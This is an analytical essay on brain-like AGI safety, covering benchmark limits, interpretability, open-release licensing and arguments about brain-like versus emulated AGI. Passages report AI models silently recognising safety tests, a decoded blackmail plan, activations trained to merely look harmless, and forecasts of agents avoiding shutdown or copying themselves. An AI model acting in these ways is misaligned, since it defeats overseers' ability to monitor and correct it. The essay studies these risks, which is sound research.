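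Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks models by such measures in the hope that developers will gradually find more brain-like ones. Mineault and colleagues plotted its visual scores on nine datasets and found almost no progress in six years. They suggest that the models may be too alike, the scores too noisy, or the tests too weak to tell different models apart. As an example of a weak test, they cite one that compared a network trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. Both were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to English podcasts, although the listeners spoke only English and were presumably not translating from German.

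*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Models with different architectures, training data and goals tied for the best score in most visual regions. Measured by linear predictivity, the best models matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did. Taken at face value, these results would mean that several quite different models all see as people do.

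Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test based on how each region relates to all the others. Suppose activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 with a score of 0.8, a middle visual area with 0.5 and a late one with 0.3. A model that scores 0.8 on all three predicts V1 as well as another person's V1 does, but it doesn't resemble V1 because it predicts the later areas too well. These patterns were very consistent from person to person, and no model fully matched them. The V-JEPA models, which scored highest overall on the ordinary measures, did badly on this test in most regions.

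Other studies support the same caution. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) reports high similarity to the brain across models with different architectures, training data and training methods. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) notes that most earlier studies compared finished models that differed in all of these ways at once, so nobody could tell what made a model resemble the brain. According to *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), some critics of the similarity measures have found that simple features can count for too much in the scores, and that small changes to the input can disrupt the results of representational similarity analysis.

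*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compares seven models that handle several kinds of input, such as pictures and sound, with activity across the whole cortex. The models ranked in nearly the same order for each of four participants, with an average rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The test evidently measures something stable, but a test can rank models consistently without measuring whether they share a mechanism with the brain.

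The Initiative could also compare the software's wiring with the brain's, but this has a similar problem. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025) compares language models and other transformers with the brain using statistics about their networks of connections, and warns that two networks can have identical statistics but perform completely different computations. A BIF is far more specific than a few statistics, but two systems that match the same BIF could still perform completely different computations.

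A brain-like design might do better than ordinary models on Höfling and colleagues' stricter test. In six of the visual regions they studied, the pattern of relations resembled the physical connections that other researchers had mapped in 1,065 people. A system that copied those connections might reproduce the pattern more closely. Nobody has yet built a system from BRAs that covers enough of the visual cortex to test this.

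### Interpretability of language models

Researchers have made progress in interpreting language models, even though these models aren't based on a map of the brain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers inside it, into ordinary English. The company used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One test gave the model information that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Its response declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the decoded activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

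In ten of 16 evaluations, the method detected unspoken recognition of a test more than 5% of the time. In most of the evaluations, the model almost never mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers also gave the method to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. Another Anthropic paper, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts*, identifies a region inside Claude that holds a few concepts the model is using but hasn't yet put into words. In one case, these concepts revealed a blackmail plan before the model wrote anything.

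Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the text decoded from a model's activations can contain false claims and varies with the layer of the network researchers examine. He also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking activations might teach it to produce activations that merely decode as harmless. Brain-based readings would carry the same risk. If developers trained an AGI until its empathy module looked right, the module's activity would no longer be good evidence of empathy.

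Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed interpretability research in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026). They report that researchers have found interpretable features in very large models, traced some of the circuits behind particular tasks and changed behaviour in targeted ways. But many behaviours remain unexplained, and methods that work in the laboratory often fail on unfamiliar inputs. The more detailed methods also need a lot of computation. One of them, which builds a simpler stand-in for the model, can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. They conclude that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is "largely untested".

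Research on small neural networks also gives reason to worry about relying on a single HCD. In 2023 a team published an explanation of how such networks had learned a type of algebra. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a year later a third team showed that both were incomplete. All three teams had complete access to the networks, which were much simpler than a brain.

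At present, language models are easier to inspect because researchers already have tools that work on them and have used these tools to find things that were not in the models' output. Brain-based interpretability is a proposal for a system that nobody has built. Some of these tools might work on brain-like AGI, but researchers developed most of them for transformers. They have adapted a few to networks with internal loops, with varying success, and would also have to make them work on a system that keeps learning.

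### What labels and damage tests can add

The Initiative's best reply is that its method gives researchers hypotheses to test. A researcher studying an unlabelled network has to discover which parts matter before asking what they do. A developer of a brain-like AI would start with a diagram showing where memories should form, where the system should calculate values and which connection should carry the error signal. Some of the diagram's labels will be wrong, but researchers can check and correct them.

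An engineer could start with the line that carries the TD error, δ. Suppose she records it for a day in an AI that answers customers' questions, and δ jumps to +0.8 when a customer gives praise but stays near 0 when the AI solves a customer's problem. The AI may have come to care about praise and not about solving problems, or it may care about solving problems but have fully expected to solve them, which would also keep δ near 0. To tell which, the engineer would also have to read the values the AI assigns to these situations. She could then check her conclusion by withholding praise and watching how the AI's behaviour changes.

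Yamakawa's idea of damaging the software on purpose is another check. If designers have labelled a module as the amygdala, switching it off should stop the AI from learning new fears. If the AI still learns them, either the label is wrong or another module now performs that function. Researchers switch off parts of language models too, but Mineault and colleagues note that this often fails to remove unwanted behaviour because the models have several ways of producing it. Modules that learn together might develop the same redundancy. Yamakawa's plan to replace fixed-rule components one at a time could help, because developers would have a record of what each component did before it began to learn.

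The labels will be least useful for complicated misbehaviour. The brain has no known region for deception, and a person who plans a fraud uses memory, language and foresight in the normal way. An AI could likewise plan a fraud while every module works as its HCD describes. Damage tests can find modules that are broken or mislabelled, but to find a dishonest plan, researchers would have to examine what the working modules had learned.

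### Conversation and honest reasons

Yamakawa's claim about conversation was more distinctive in 2017 than it is now. Language models talk fluently with people without a brain-like architecture, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A brain-like AGI might still understand people better in some respects. Mineault and colleagues worry that an AI without a human grasp of causes, context and social norms will misread its instructions in unfamiliar situations. If a human-like design provided that grasp, people wouldn't have to spell out everything they meant.

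Barez and colleagues describe how a language model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, partly because it has learned how people usually explain themselves. Training can make these explanations more truthful, and some models have learned to report hidden objectives with high accuracy. But a model's denial can't establish that it has no hidden objective, since a deceptive model would give the same answer.

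It's not clear that a brain-like AGI would explain its own behavior more reliably. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they did something, and Byrnes's charming salesperson probably couldn't list the habits that close a sale. An AGI that closely reproduced human thought might have the same gaps in self-knowledge, and could lie as people do. People might also trust it too much because its explanations sounded familiar.

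Easy communication also gives the AI influence over people. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) warns that systems designed to model emotion or social understanding raise the possibility of manipulation.

### Predicting a fast mind that can copy and edit itself

The case for predictability is that people have a lifetime of practice at predicting one another. They know that a tired person makes mistakes and that an insulted one may want revenge. If an AGI thought in a similar way, people could start from this knowledge when predicting its behavior, which they could not do with a completely alien system. The knowledge would be most reliable for an AGI that operated at human speed, among people, with abilities like theirs.

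Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times faster than a person, which would put it well outside those conditions. In one hour it would do as much thinking as a person does in about six weeks without sleep. If it spent that hour reconsidering everything, its supervisor's knowledge of it might be out of date by the end. Similarly, if researchers took a week to interpret a snapshot of its modules, their report would describe the AGI as it was 19 years earlier in its own experience.

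Copying makes prediction harder still. A thousand copies running at that speed would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. They would start out identical, but each would learn from different events. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point about replicating human minds, noting that even identical twins can lead very different lives. The copies might also cooperate more closely than any group of people, or split into factions, and history offers no precedent because no human society has consisted of copies of one person.

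An AGI that edits itself could lose its resemblance to the brain. Suppose it merges its memory and planning modules because the combined version is faster. The BRA no longer describes it, so the labels and damage tests based on the BRA no longer apply, and experience with people becomes a poorer guide to its behavior. Researchers could check the new version from the beginning, but an AGI running at a thousand times human speed might change again before they finished. *NeuroAI and Beyond* points out that continual learning creates new difficulties for certification even in systems that don't rewrite their own design.

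People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps, as when they expect Magnus Carlsen to beat a beginner at chess without knowing his moves. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes similarly predicts that capable agents that care about the state of the world weeks or months ahead will tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any long-term goal. People have such goals too, but they also care about other things, such as how they behave along the way. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI could have a similar mix of motivations, although nobody yet knows exactly how to produce it.

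Such a forecast depends mostly on knowing the AGI's goals, so it would fail if the AGI could rewrite its reward function. Developers would have to prevent it from modifying that function, and they would need the same safeguard for a reinforcement learner that was not brain-like.

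## Open development as protection against monopoly

An AGI that shared human values could still serve its owner at everyone else's expense. Yamakawa's answer to that danger was open development.

### From a shared reference to a public good

The argument starts from the fact that nobody owns the brain's design. Yamakawa suggested in 2021 that AGI researchers could agree on a brain-like architecture as a milestone, even though machines don't have to stay within biological limits. He counted at least 72 AGI projects at the end of 2020. Fifteen had started since 2017, mostly in the private sector. Many projects had their own architectures, so programmers could not easily transfer an improvement in one project's memory system to another project.

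Published specifications are meant to solve this problem by letting even a small university group build a module that fits other people's modules. Everyone else can then build on each contribution. A company working alone would have to outdo everyone who shares the design, so it would be less likely to become AGI's sole owner. Yamakawa left that last step mostly implicit.

In his 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that AGI would belong to all of humanity on the condition that its developers successfully controlled the whole brain architecture. Publishing a design doesn't provide that control, because a company can take the public design, add its own data and computers, and keep the finished system to itself. Large companies already use Linux, the free operating system, to run services whose code they keep secret.

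Yamakawa worried that concentration would be dangerous as well as unfair. He expected people and organisations that could use AI well to become far more productive while others fell behind, and he thought the resulting discontent could lead to war. He suggested a basic income as one remedy, perhaps 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month in Japan.

### Specification, code and trained system

Developers can publish a specification, the code that implements it, or a trained system. A trained system consists of the code and what it has learned, which is stored mostly as numbers called weights.

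| What developers publish | What a user still has to provide | What the Initiative has released |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Software, a reward function, training and computers | BRAs for some brain regions |
| Code | Training and computers | Development tools, but no whole-brain program |
| Trained system | Computers to run it | No AGI, since nobody has built one from BRAs |

A specification gives the weakest protection against monopoly because it leaves the most expensive work to the user. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Power over AI would then depend more on existing wealth. A free design for an AGI with hundreds of modules might be most useful to the owner of the largest data centre.

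A specification is also the least dangerous of the three to publish. In *Clopen AI*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) argued that developers should decide separately whether to publish each kind of technical information. She considered papers and data safer to share than code, because a working program is hard to reconstruct from them. She called releasing all the code for an AGI "extremely unsafe", since anyone with enough computing power could run it, and the AGI might be difficult to shut down or to stop from copying itself across the internet.

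By this standard, the Initiative publishes the safer kind of information, because a description is difficult to turn into a program. But the Initiative created the BRA format to reduce that difficulty, and AI systems that write code reduce it further.

Krakovna also proposed publishing the code for a system's objective without the code for achieving it, so that outsiders could check the objective. The Initiative does almost the reverse, publishing the structure of the learning system and leaving the reward function to whoever builds the system.

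### The Initiative's terms of release

When a contributor submits a design to BRAES, software checks its format before the expert review. The Initiative publishes accepted designs immediately.

BRAES gives the licence as CC-BY 4.0, under which anyone, including a company, may copy and adapt the data if they credit the source. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's design guide names CC-BY in one place but CC-BY-SA in two others, including the consent that contributors must give. CC-BY-SA also requires anyone who shares an adapted version to share it on the same terms.

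The difference between CC-BY and CC-BY-SA matters for preventing monopoly. A company could improve a design and sell the new version on restrictive terms under CC-BY but not under CC-BY-SA, although it could still keep its improvements secret under either licence. Neither licence is likely to cover a program that a company writes from a design, because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself.

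The Thousand Brains Project, which builds on the work of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, has gone further. A member of the team explains in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a discussion on its web forum, that the project releases its source code and training data under the permissive MIT licence. It also files patents and pledges not to enforce them, so that it can defend open users against legal attacks. Creative Commons licences don't cover patents, but publication still gives the Initiative's designs some protection, since it is hard to patent something already public.

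The Initiative's reviewers check a design's biological plausibility but not its safety. The published rules also set no conditions for withholding or delaying a design that passes. These gaps are understandable for a design of an eye reflex, but the same rules would apply to a design of the whole brain.

### The small room

Yamakawa's own account of existential risk seems to count against giving everyone access to AGI. In the 2017 interview, he asked his interviewers to imagine people in a large field with only bamboo spears. Some might kill each other, but they would be very unlikely to wipe out everyone. He then imagined people with bombs in a very small room, where any one explosion could kill them all. He said ten people might be able to watch and trust one another, but he could not imagine trusting ten billion.

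In his view, technology is moving humanity from the field to the room, because weapons are getting stronger and distance gives less protection. Defences also improve, but he thought there would inevitably be periods when they were too weak to stop an attack that could destroy humanity.

He suggested that one could calculate a "half-life" for humanity from the number of people able to destroy it. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, they act independently, and nobody can stop them. If there are N such people, the time by which humanity has a 50% chance of having died out is about

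693,000 / N years.

For ten people, that is about 69,000 years. For ten million, Yamakawa's example, it is about 25 days. He warned that the calculation becomes very complicated once it includes people who try to prevent the disaster, and he wasn't sure how valuable it would be. But it shows why he cared so much about the number of people. If N grows a thousandfold, each person has to become a thousand times less likely to act to keep the risk the same.

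A freely available AGI would increase N if it could help its user make a weapon capable of killing everyone. Yamakawa expected AI to speed up the development of such weapons, and he thought the risk would rise further if AIs themselves began making decisions about these weapons. An AGI "shared with all of humanity" therefore conflicts with his account of risk if it means everyone gets a copy.

People can own something together without each having direct access to it, just as a city's residents can own its waterworks without each having a key to the treatment plant. Yamakawa's July 2015 sketch of a future society is closer to this idea, since people control the basic directions of a system too complex for anyone to understand completely. In the interview, he also predicted that the United Nations, governments and companies would jointly control AI, and that some AIs would monitor others. He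 hoped that if a genius somehow completed AGI overnight, that person would consult Japan, and he wanted the Initiative to be able to help.

Joint ownership requires an institution that decides who may use the AGI and for what. An open licence doesn't create one, and it could make such an institution's work harder, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published design closely fits this definition, but being unable to keep anyone out is dangerous in Yamakawa's small room.

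He also wanted AI to help people settle in space, so that a single attack would be less likely to reach everyone. But he expected a human-level AGI to overtake all of humanity within days or months, so the most dangerous period could be over long before many people had left Earth.

Whether openness prevents monopoly depends largely on how much computing power an AGI needs. If it needs an enormous data centre, few people could run it even if it were completely open. N would stay small, but a handful of governments and companies would still control AGI. If it runs on an ordinary computer, openness could break their control but also give everyone a weapon of mass destruction. Robots might be a mixed case. A sceptic in the Thousand Brains discussion observed that anyone can rent a powerful server, but few people have access to production lines and supply chains.

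### Competition and the option to pause

Bostrom reasons much as Yamakawa does about the number of groups that have a technology, but he is more doubtful about openness. He imagines a technology that makes a destructive microorganism cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against. The more independent groups have the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the organism, perhaps by accident.

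He divides the long-term challenge into the control problem of making an AI do what its designers intend and the political problem of ensuring that people use it for the common good. Openness helps with part of the political problem because it makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits, but it may worsen the control problem by narrowing the gap between competitors.

Suppose a developer has finished an AGI except for a safety mechanism that will take another six months. A developer with a long lead can wait, but one with many close rivals may lose the lead to someone less careful. If each team able to finish has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that twenty teams deciding independently all wait is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Developers face the same pressure if a safe AI is slower than an unsafe one.

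This is a problem for Yamakawa's claim that open co-creation would help avoid a race. But Bostrom also argues that developers have less incentive to cut corners if they believe the winner will share the benefits, which may support the claim.

Outsiders have little reason to trust a policy of openness that an organization can reverse. In its charter, OpenAI lists publishing most of its research among the public goods it provides "today". The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who co-founded the open-source AGI project OpenCog in 2008, warned in OpenAI's early days that it had not committed to long-term openness. Goertzel's web page on open AI also lists the Initiative among the open-source AGI projects. The Initiative can't withdraw the Creative Commons licences on designs it has already released, so those designs should stay open. But nobody who uses the designs has promised to share any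 AGI that results.

Some people hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom replies that AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw, and that open development makes a common template more likely. The Initiative's method would add to this risk, because merge development deliberately makes separate programs more alike. If all the systems used the same faulty amygdala module, for example, they might all fail to learn that a certain action was dangerous.

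Bostrom argues that openness also has safety benefits. Developers get less objective feedback on safety than on performance, which makes it easier to fool themselves about safety, so outside critics may improve safety work more than other work. He also thinks openness has fewer downsides while advanced AI is still far away, because the information would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. This is a good defence of publishing partial designs years in advance. It is weaker later, when closing the project might be safer but would give up the protection against monopoly.

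### Simple tricks and complicated systems

Goertzel is much more favourable to openness. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, accept that terrorists could copy an open project and make something very destructive. But they observe that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because their members seldom have the skills to turn it into working technology. They also don't trust secrecy to keep AGI safe, since an insider might defect or outsiders might take the project by force. They conclude that neither openness nor secrecy is a complete solution.

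Their observation about skills supports openness less now that AI can do much of the programming. It supports openness even less in the case of the BRA format, which is meant to lower the skill needed.

Goertzel (2016) argues in *Transparent AGI* that the choice between open and secret development depends on what form AGI takes. If one simple trick would make a system dramatically better than its predecessors, one could reasonably keep it secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. If AGI is a complicated combination of many components, the secret will probably leak over years of development as employees change jobs, and a large community can contribute more to such a system.

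The Initiative's AGI would seem to be a complicated system, with hundreds of modules. But if the neocortex's repeated circuitry provides the shortcut to AGI that many researchers hope for, the first BRA to describe that circuitry correctly might be very close to a simple trick. Goertzel's reasoning would then favour keeping that BRA secret, even if the Initiative had been right to publish all the others.

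Goertzel also expects open development to produce a better AGI, because commercial goals lead developers to overlook some risks. Hibbard, another advocate of open AI development, argued in 2008 that if nobody can prove an AI will stay friendly, as many people as possible should examine its design for flaws. This would help find errors in a BRA, but it would not reveal much about the values of an AGI built from one, because those depend on a reward function and training that the builder may keep private.

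By 2026, Goertzel was putting more emphasis on who governs an open system. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* denies that decentralisation is automatically safe and prefers his own planned network to an "uncoordinated free-for-all" of open-weight models. It also promises a method for making such networks hard for adversaries to copy and take over. His *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* predicts that any AGI that one faction can capture will almost certainly be captured, and proposes a foundation with irrevocable control over the mission as the remedy. The Initiative has a public mission and is a non-profit, but its licences give it no say in how others run an AGI built from its designs.

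### Rules for open models and open designs

Most of the recent debate is about open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety practices vary widely between developers and countries, with no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes choosing among several levels of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

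The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* supports openness more strongly. It recommends open weights as the default because they spread the technology quickly, along with brief documentation that lets outsiders audit a model. Public programmes could pay for complete releases for scientific use.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests a compromise in case open models catch up with closed ones. For a fixed period before releasing a new model's weights, developers would have to let people use the model to strengthen their defences. Security researchers similarly give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. The proposal fits Yamakawa's account of risk quite well, since it would give defenders a head start.

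These rules don't transfer easily to brain designs. The developer of an open-weight model can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, from its training data before release. Users who wanted to restore that knowledge would have to find the material and retrain the model themselves. A BRA has no training data to filter, so whoever builds a system from it decides what the system learns and what it gets rewarded for. But a BRA can't help anyone make a pathogen until someone has built and trained a system from it.

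The risks of a specification would also be much harder to assess than those of a trained model. Evaluators can ask a trained model for help with a weapon and see how useful its answers are, but they can't run a specification, so they would have to estimate how much it would speed up the development of a dangerous AGI.

The Initiative could require a safety review before it published an HCD for nearly the whole brain, which is one of its milestones. But outsiders could combine the regional designs once enough of them were public, so that review might come too late. An earlier review would make more sense, especially if partial knowledge of the brain is itself dangerous, but it would slow the open collaboration that is supposed to keep the Initiative ahead of private developers.

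## The argument that partial knowledge of the brain makes AGI more dangerous

The Initiative's leaders regard a brain-like design as a safety advantage, but several English-language writers have argued that brain-like AGI is more dangerous than the other main routes. These are whole brain emulation and designed AGI, sometimes called "de novo" AGI, which programmers build without copying the brain. An accurate emulation would keep the motives of a particular person, and engineers might understand a designed AGI well enough to choose its motives. A brain-like AGI could lack both advantages if its developers borrowed enough from the brain to make it powerful but not enough to make it care about people.

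### Early warnings

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002), an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned against copying the brain carelessly. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". He expected programmers to tidy up the brain's design as they copied it, and he wanted them to worry about leaving out something important. His example was the brain area that recognises faces, which seems useless for an early AI. Studies of brain injury suggest that people also use this area to become expert at fine visual distinctions, so a programmer who left it out might weaken the machine's vision in general.

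Yudkowsky was discussing how to make AI work, and the danger he had in mind was failure. He described intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts, like a body, which stops altogether if someone removes the heart. If that is right, an incomplete copy of a brain may do nothing useful, which is slightly reassuring. The later argument depends on the opposite assumption, that some of the parts are enough to produce a working system.

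Many people who worried about AGI initially hoped that emulation would come first. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon, who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, reported that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, she explained that emulated people could run much faster than the rest of us. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety.

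Salamon was less sure that anyone could make emulation arrive first. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI. She left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser then wrote a report on a two-day workshop that followed a conference in 2011. Its conclusions appear in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The deciding reason was that this work would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which the group thought would make a good outcome less likely. The group also estimated only about a 14% chance of success if designed AI came first.

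The workshop report also predicted that brain-like AI would arrive before emulation. One reader disputed this in the LessWrong discussion. He agreed that software neurons would come first, but said that getting from neurons to a mind might be as hard as getting from transistors to a mind. Another replied that evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, and that engineers have a working example of how to connect them. This reply is close to Yamakawa's reason for using the brain as a guide.

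### The ranking of the three routes

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected brain-like AGI to be less safe than designed AGI, for two reasons. Developers might copy and combine parts of the brain's design without understanding how the whole works, and the resulting system would lack human motives by default. He acknowledged that some designed systems would be more dangerous than some brain-like ones.

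In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published that September, Bostrom (2014) compared developers who copy the brain to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. He preferred a mathematical approach because it would be more likely to force developers to understand their system, ideally well enough to prove theorems about how it will behave. For the same reason, he objected to methods that rely on sheer computing power, so part of his criticism applies to any system whose makers don't understand it, including today's large neural networks.

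Bostrom's main reason against promoting emulation research was that it might produce brain-like AGI before it produced an emulation. He also didn't rank emulation clearly above designed AGI. Emulations might inherit human motives, but only if the copies were very accurate, and people can be selfish and cruel. Someone would probably also build a more powerful designed AGI later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions.

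An example with made-up numbers shows how much this last point matters. Suppose designed AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first. Emulation has a 10% chance, and it lowers the risk from a later designed AGI to 20%, because emulated people help to control it. The total risk with emulation first is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, slightly lower than 30%. But suppose a push for emulation succeeds only half the time and otherwise produces a brain-like AGI with a 40% risk. The average risk of pushing is then 34%, which is higher than the 30% risk of not pushing.

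Bostrom's advice therefore depended on circumstances. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter, promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about controlling designed AI, is less worried about brain-like AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed with Bostrom that brain-like AGI is the worst route, but ranked emulation first and designed AGI second. He plotted expected safety against likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more brain-like, it gets messier, and developers find it harder to give it values of their choice. The system also contains human values only when the likeness is very close. Eth gave no figures for these two effects, but hypothetical scores can illustrate them. If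 designed AGI scores 6 for ease of alignment and 0 for inherited values, brain-like AGI might score 3 and 1, and an accurate emulation 1 and 8. The totals of 6, 4 and 9 produce the shape he drew.

He concluded that people should speed up emulation only in ways that help it much more than they help brain-like AGI. He suggested nanoscale probes that measure activity inside and between living neurons, since he thought emulation was unlikely without them. But he also wrote that the probes would be very useful to neuroscience in general, which he thought was one of the two things brain-like AGI needs most. The probes might therefore help emulation only slightly more than they help brain-like AGI.

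Ranking brain-like AGI low on safety is now standard in part of the AI safety community. LessWrong's short reference entry *Neuromorphic AI* describes it as less safe than both alternatives because it has neither emulation's faithful copy of human values nor the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow.

### Partial emulations

The argument is that research toward emulation produces partial results long before it produces an emulation, and that these results are enough to build AGI. Such an AGI would not have human motives, so the research would raise the risk of catastrophe even if a finished emulation would have been safe.

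Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defends this argument in a recent essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He thinks a true emulation of a person would be well worth its risks. But he expects researchers to spend many years with partial brain emulations, a term he uses to include any model or method that captures part of what makes the human brain powerful. Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron could count. He thinks solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad.

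He has good reasons to expect partial results first. Some parts of the brain are easier to reach, measure or model than others. Researchers who can copy a whole human brain must already be able to copy a piece of cortex. They could try to keep their results secret until the end, but the project would be large and would have to avoid leaks for many years.

One reader of the essay replied that a sensible project would begin with fruit flies, then move to mice and then small primates. Its researchers could test each emulation against the living animal, and an emulated mouse would be unlikely to take over the world. This approach would make emulation itself safer to develop, but it doesn't remove Benson-Tilsen's worry, because someone else could take a learning method from the mouse and use it in a much larger system.

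The claim that partial results are enough for AGI is harder to assess. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes doubts that scientists will soon understand everything that even the simplest worm's nervous system does, but he thinks developers need only the brain's high-level algorithms. Nobody has yet built AGI this way, so the claim remains a forecast, and Yudkowsky's point about interdependent parts is a reason to doubt it.

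Narrower AI systems provide some evidence for this argument. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. Mineault gives neuroscience more credit in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, saying it inspired artificial neurons, reinforcement learning and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. If Mineault is right, engineers have several times taken useful principles from the brain with only a rough idea of how it works, and without bringing human motives along with them.

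The order in which results arrive may make the problem worse. Another reader of the essay recalled that the most promising methods of fine brain imaging reach only the outer few millimetres or centimetres. The cortex is on the outside and the hypothalamus is deep inside, so these methods would reveal more about learning than about motives. Someone else replied that ultrasound can already image blood vessels throughout the skull and might one day resolve single neurons at any depth.

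### How far the argument reaches the Initiative

The Initiative isn't trying to emulate anyone, but the argument needs fewer steps when applied to it. The Initiative is deliberately trying to build the brain-like AGI that Bostrom feared emulation researchers would produce by accident. It also accepts the argument's most doubtful step, since its central hypothesis is that a coarse imitation of the brain is enough for general intelligence.

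Yamakawa's policy of adding detail only as needed creates a further problem. If "needed" means needed for general intelligence, developers will stop adding detail once the system is capable, and the first AGI will contain little more of the brain than intelligence requires. That would place it near the bottom of the J on Eth's curve. To avoid this, the Initiative would need a second condition for stopping, such as evidence that the system has the intended social drives.

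Some emulation researchers hope to use machine learning to fill gaps in what they can measure. In his essay, Benson-Tilsen also objects that each learned part makes the copy less human, because it is easier to train a part to be useful than to train it to work as a person's would. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge. This objection applies more strongly to the Initiative, which by design uses machine learning for all its modules and copies only their arrangement from the brain. Much of the case for trusting an emulation therefore does not apply to the Initiative's approach.

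Bostrom's charge of copying without understanding applies less well to BRA-based design, because the designers have to justify the functions they assign and would learn something by doing so. But the programmers can work without that knowledge, and different people write the designs for different regions, so perhaps nobody will understand the complete system. The designers' justifications also fall far short of the mathematical proofs that Bostrom wanted.

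Eth's curve is also too simple to settle the matter, because it represents likeness to the brain as a single quantity. Two systems could copy equal amounts of the brain, but one might copy mostly the cortex while the other included the circuits behind sympathy and shame. Eth's reasons for a low score apply much more to the first system. The Initiative could therefore improve its score without coming close to emulation by giving priority to the regions that contain those circuits.

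### Research that helps safety more than capability

Byrnes has made the same distinction in reply to Benson-Tilsen. He mostly agrees that a project to emulate people would do harm, but he objects to judging all brain research together. He divides the design of a learning agent into what it gets rewarded for and how it learns to earn the reward. Developers can build AGI without choosing the rewards well, so most of them ignore that part. Research on the brain's innate drives bears on what to reward, and he expects it to help alignment much more than capability.

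Studying the innate part of the brain is also slow. Byrnes describes this part as a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own specific job, such as tracking loneliness, and estimates that researchers characterise about ten more each year. If there are 3,000, characterising them all at that pace would take 300 years. He supports large-scale mapping because it could show which groups to study first. He accepts that a map of the whole brain might bring AGI slightly closer, but considers the risk small enough to take because laboratories have already studied small pieces of cortex in great detail, so a larger map would reveal little new about how the cortex learns.

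Benson-Tilsen gave two replies. First, AI safety researchers have often said that they were accepting a little extra capability in return for a lot of safety, and he thinks the results have been bad enough to justify strong suspicion of anyone who says so again. Byrnes called this an overreaction, since people still have to evaluate each proposal. Second, Benson-Tilsen doubts that research can be both useful and safe to publish. He argues that researchers cannot know what a very intelligent mind will end up wanting unless they understand how its intelligence works, and that this is the dangerous knowledge. Byrnes responded by comparing an AGI to the next generation of people, whom parents try to bring up well without being able to predict their decisions.

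By Byrnes's test, the Initiative's designs mostly cover the wrong part of the brain, the part that learns from scratch. He would probably worry more about the HCDs than about the anatomical maps. He argues that simulating a system without understanding it is hopelessly slow. His example is the 1972 video game Pong, which the fastest modern computer can't run in real time if it simulates every transistor. The logic of the algorithm is what matters, and an HCD tries to state that logic. An HCD of the hypothalamus might be very useful for safety, but a correct HCD of the cortex would be the sort of result he fears.

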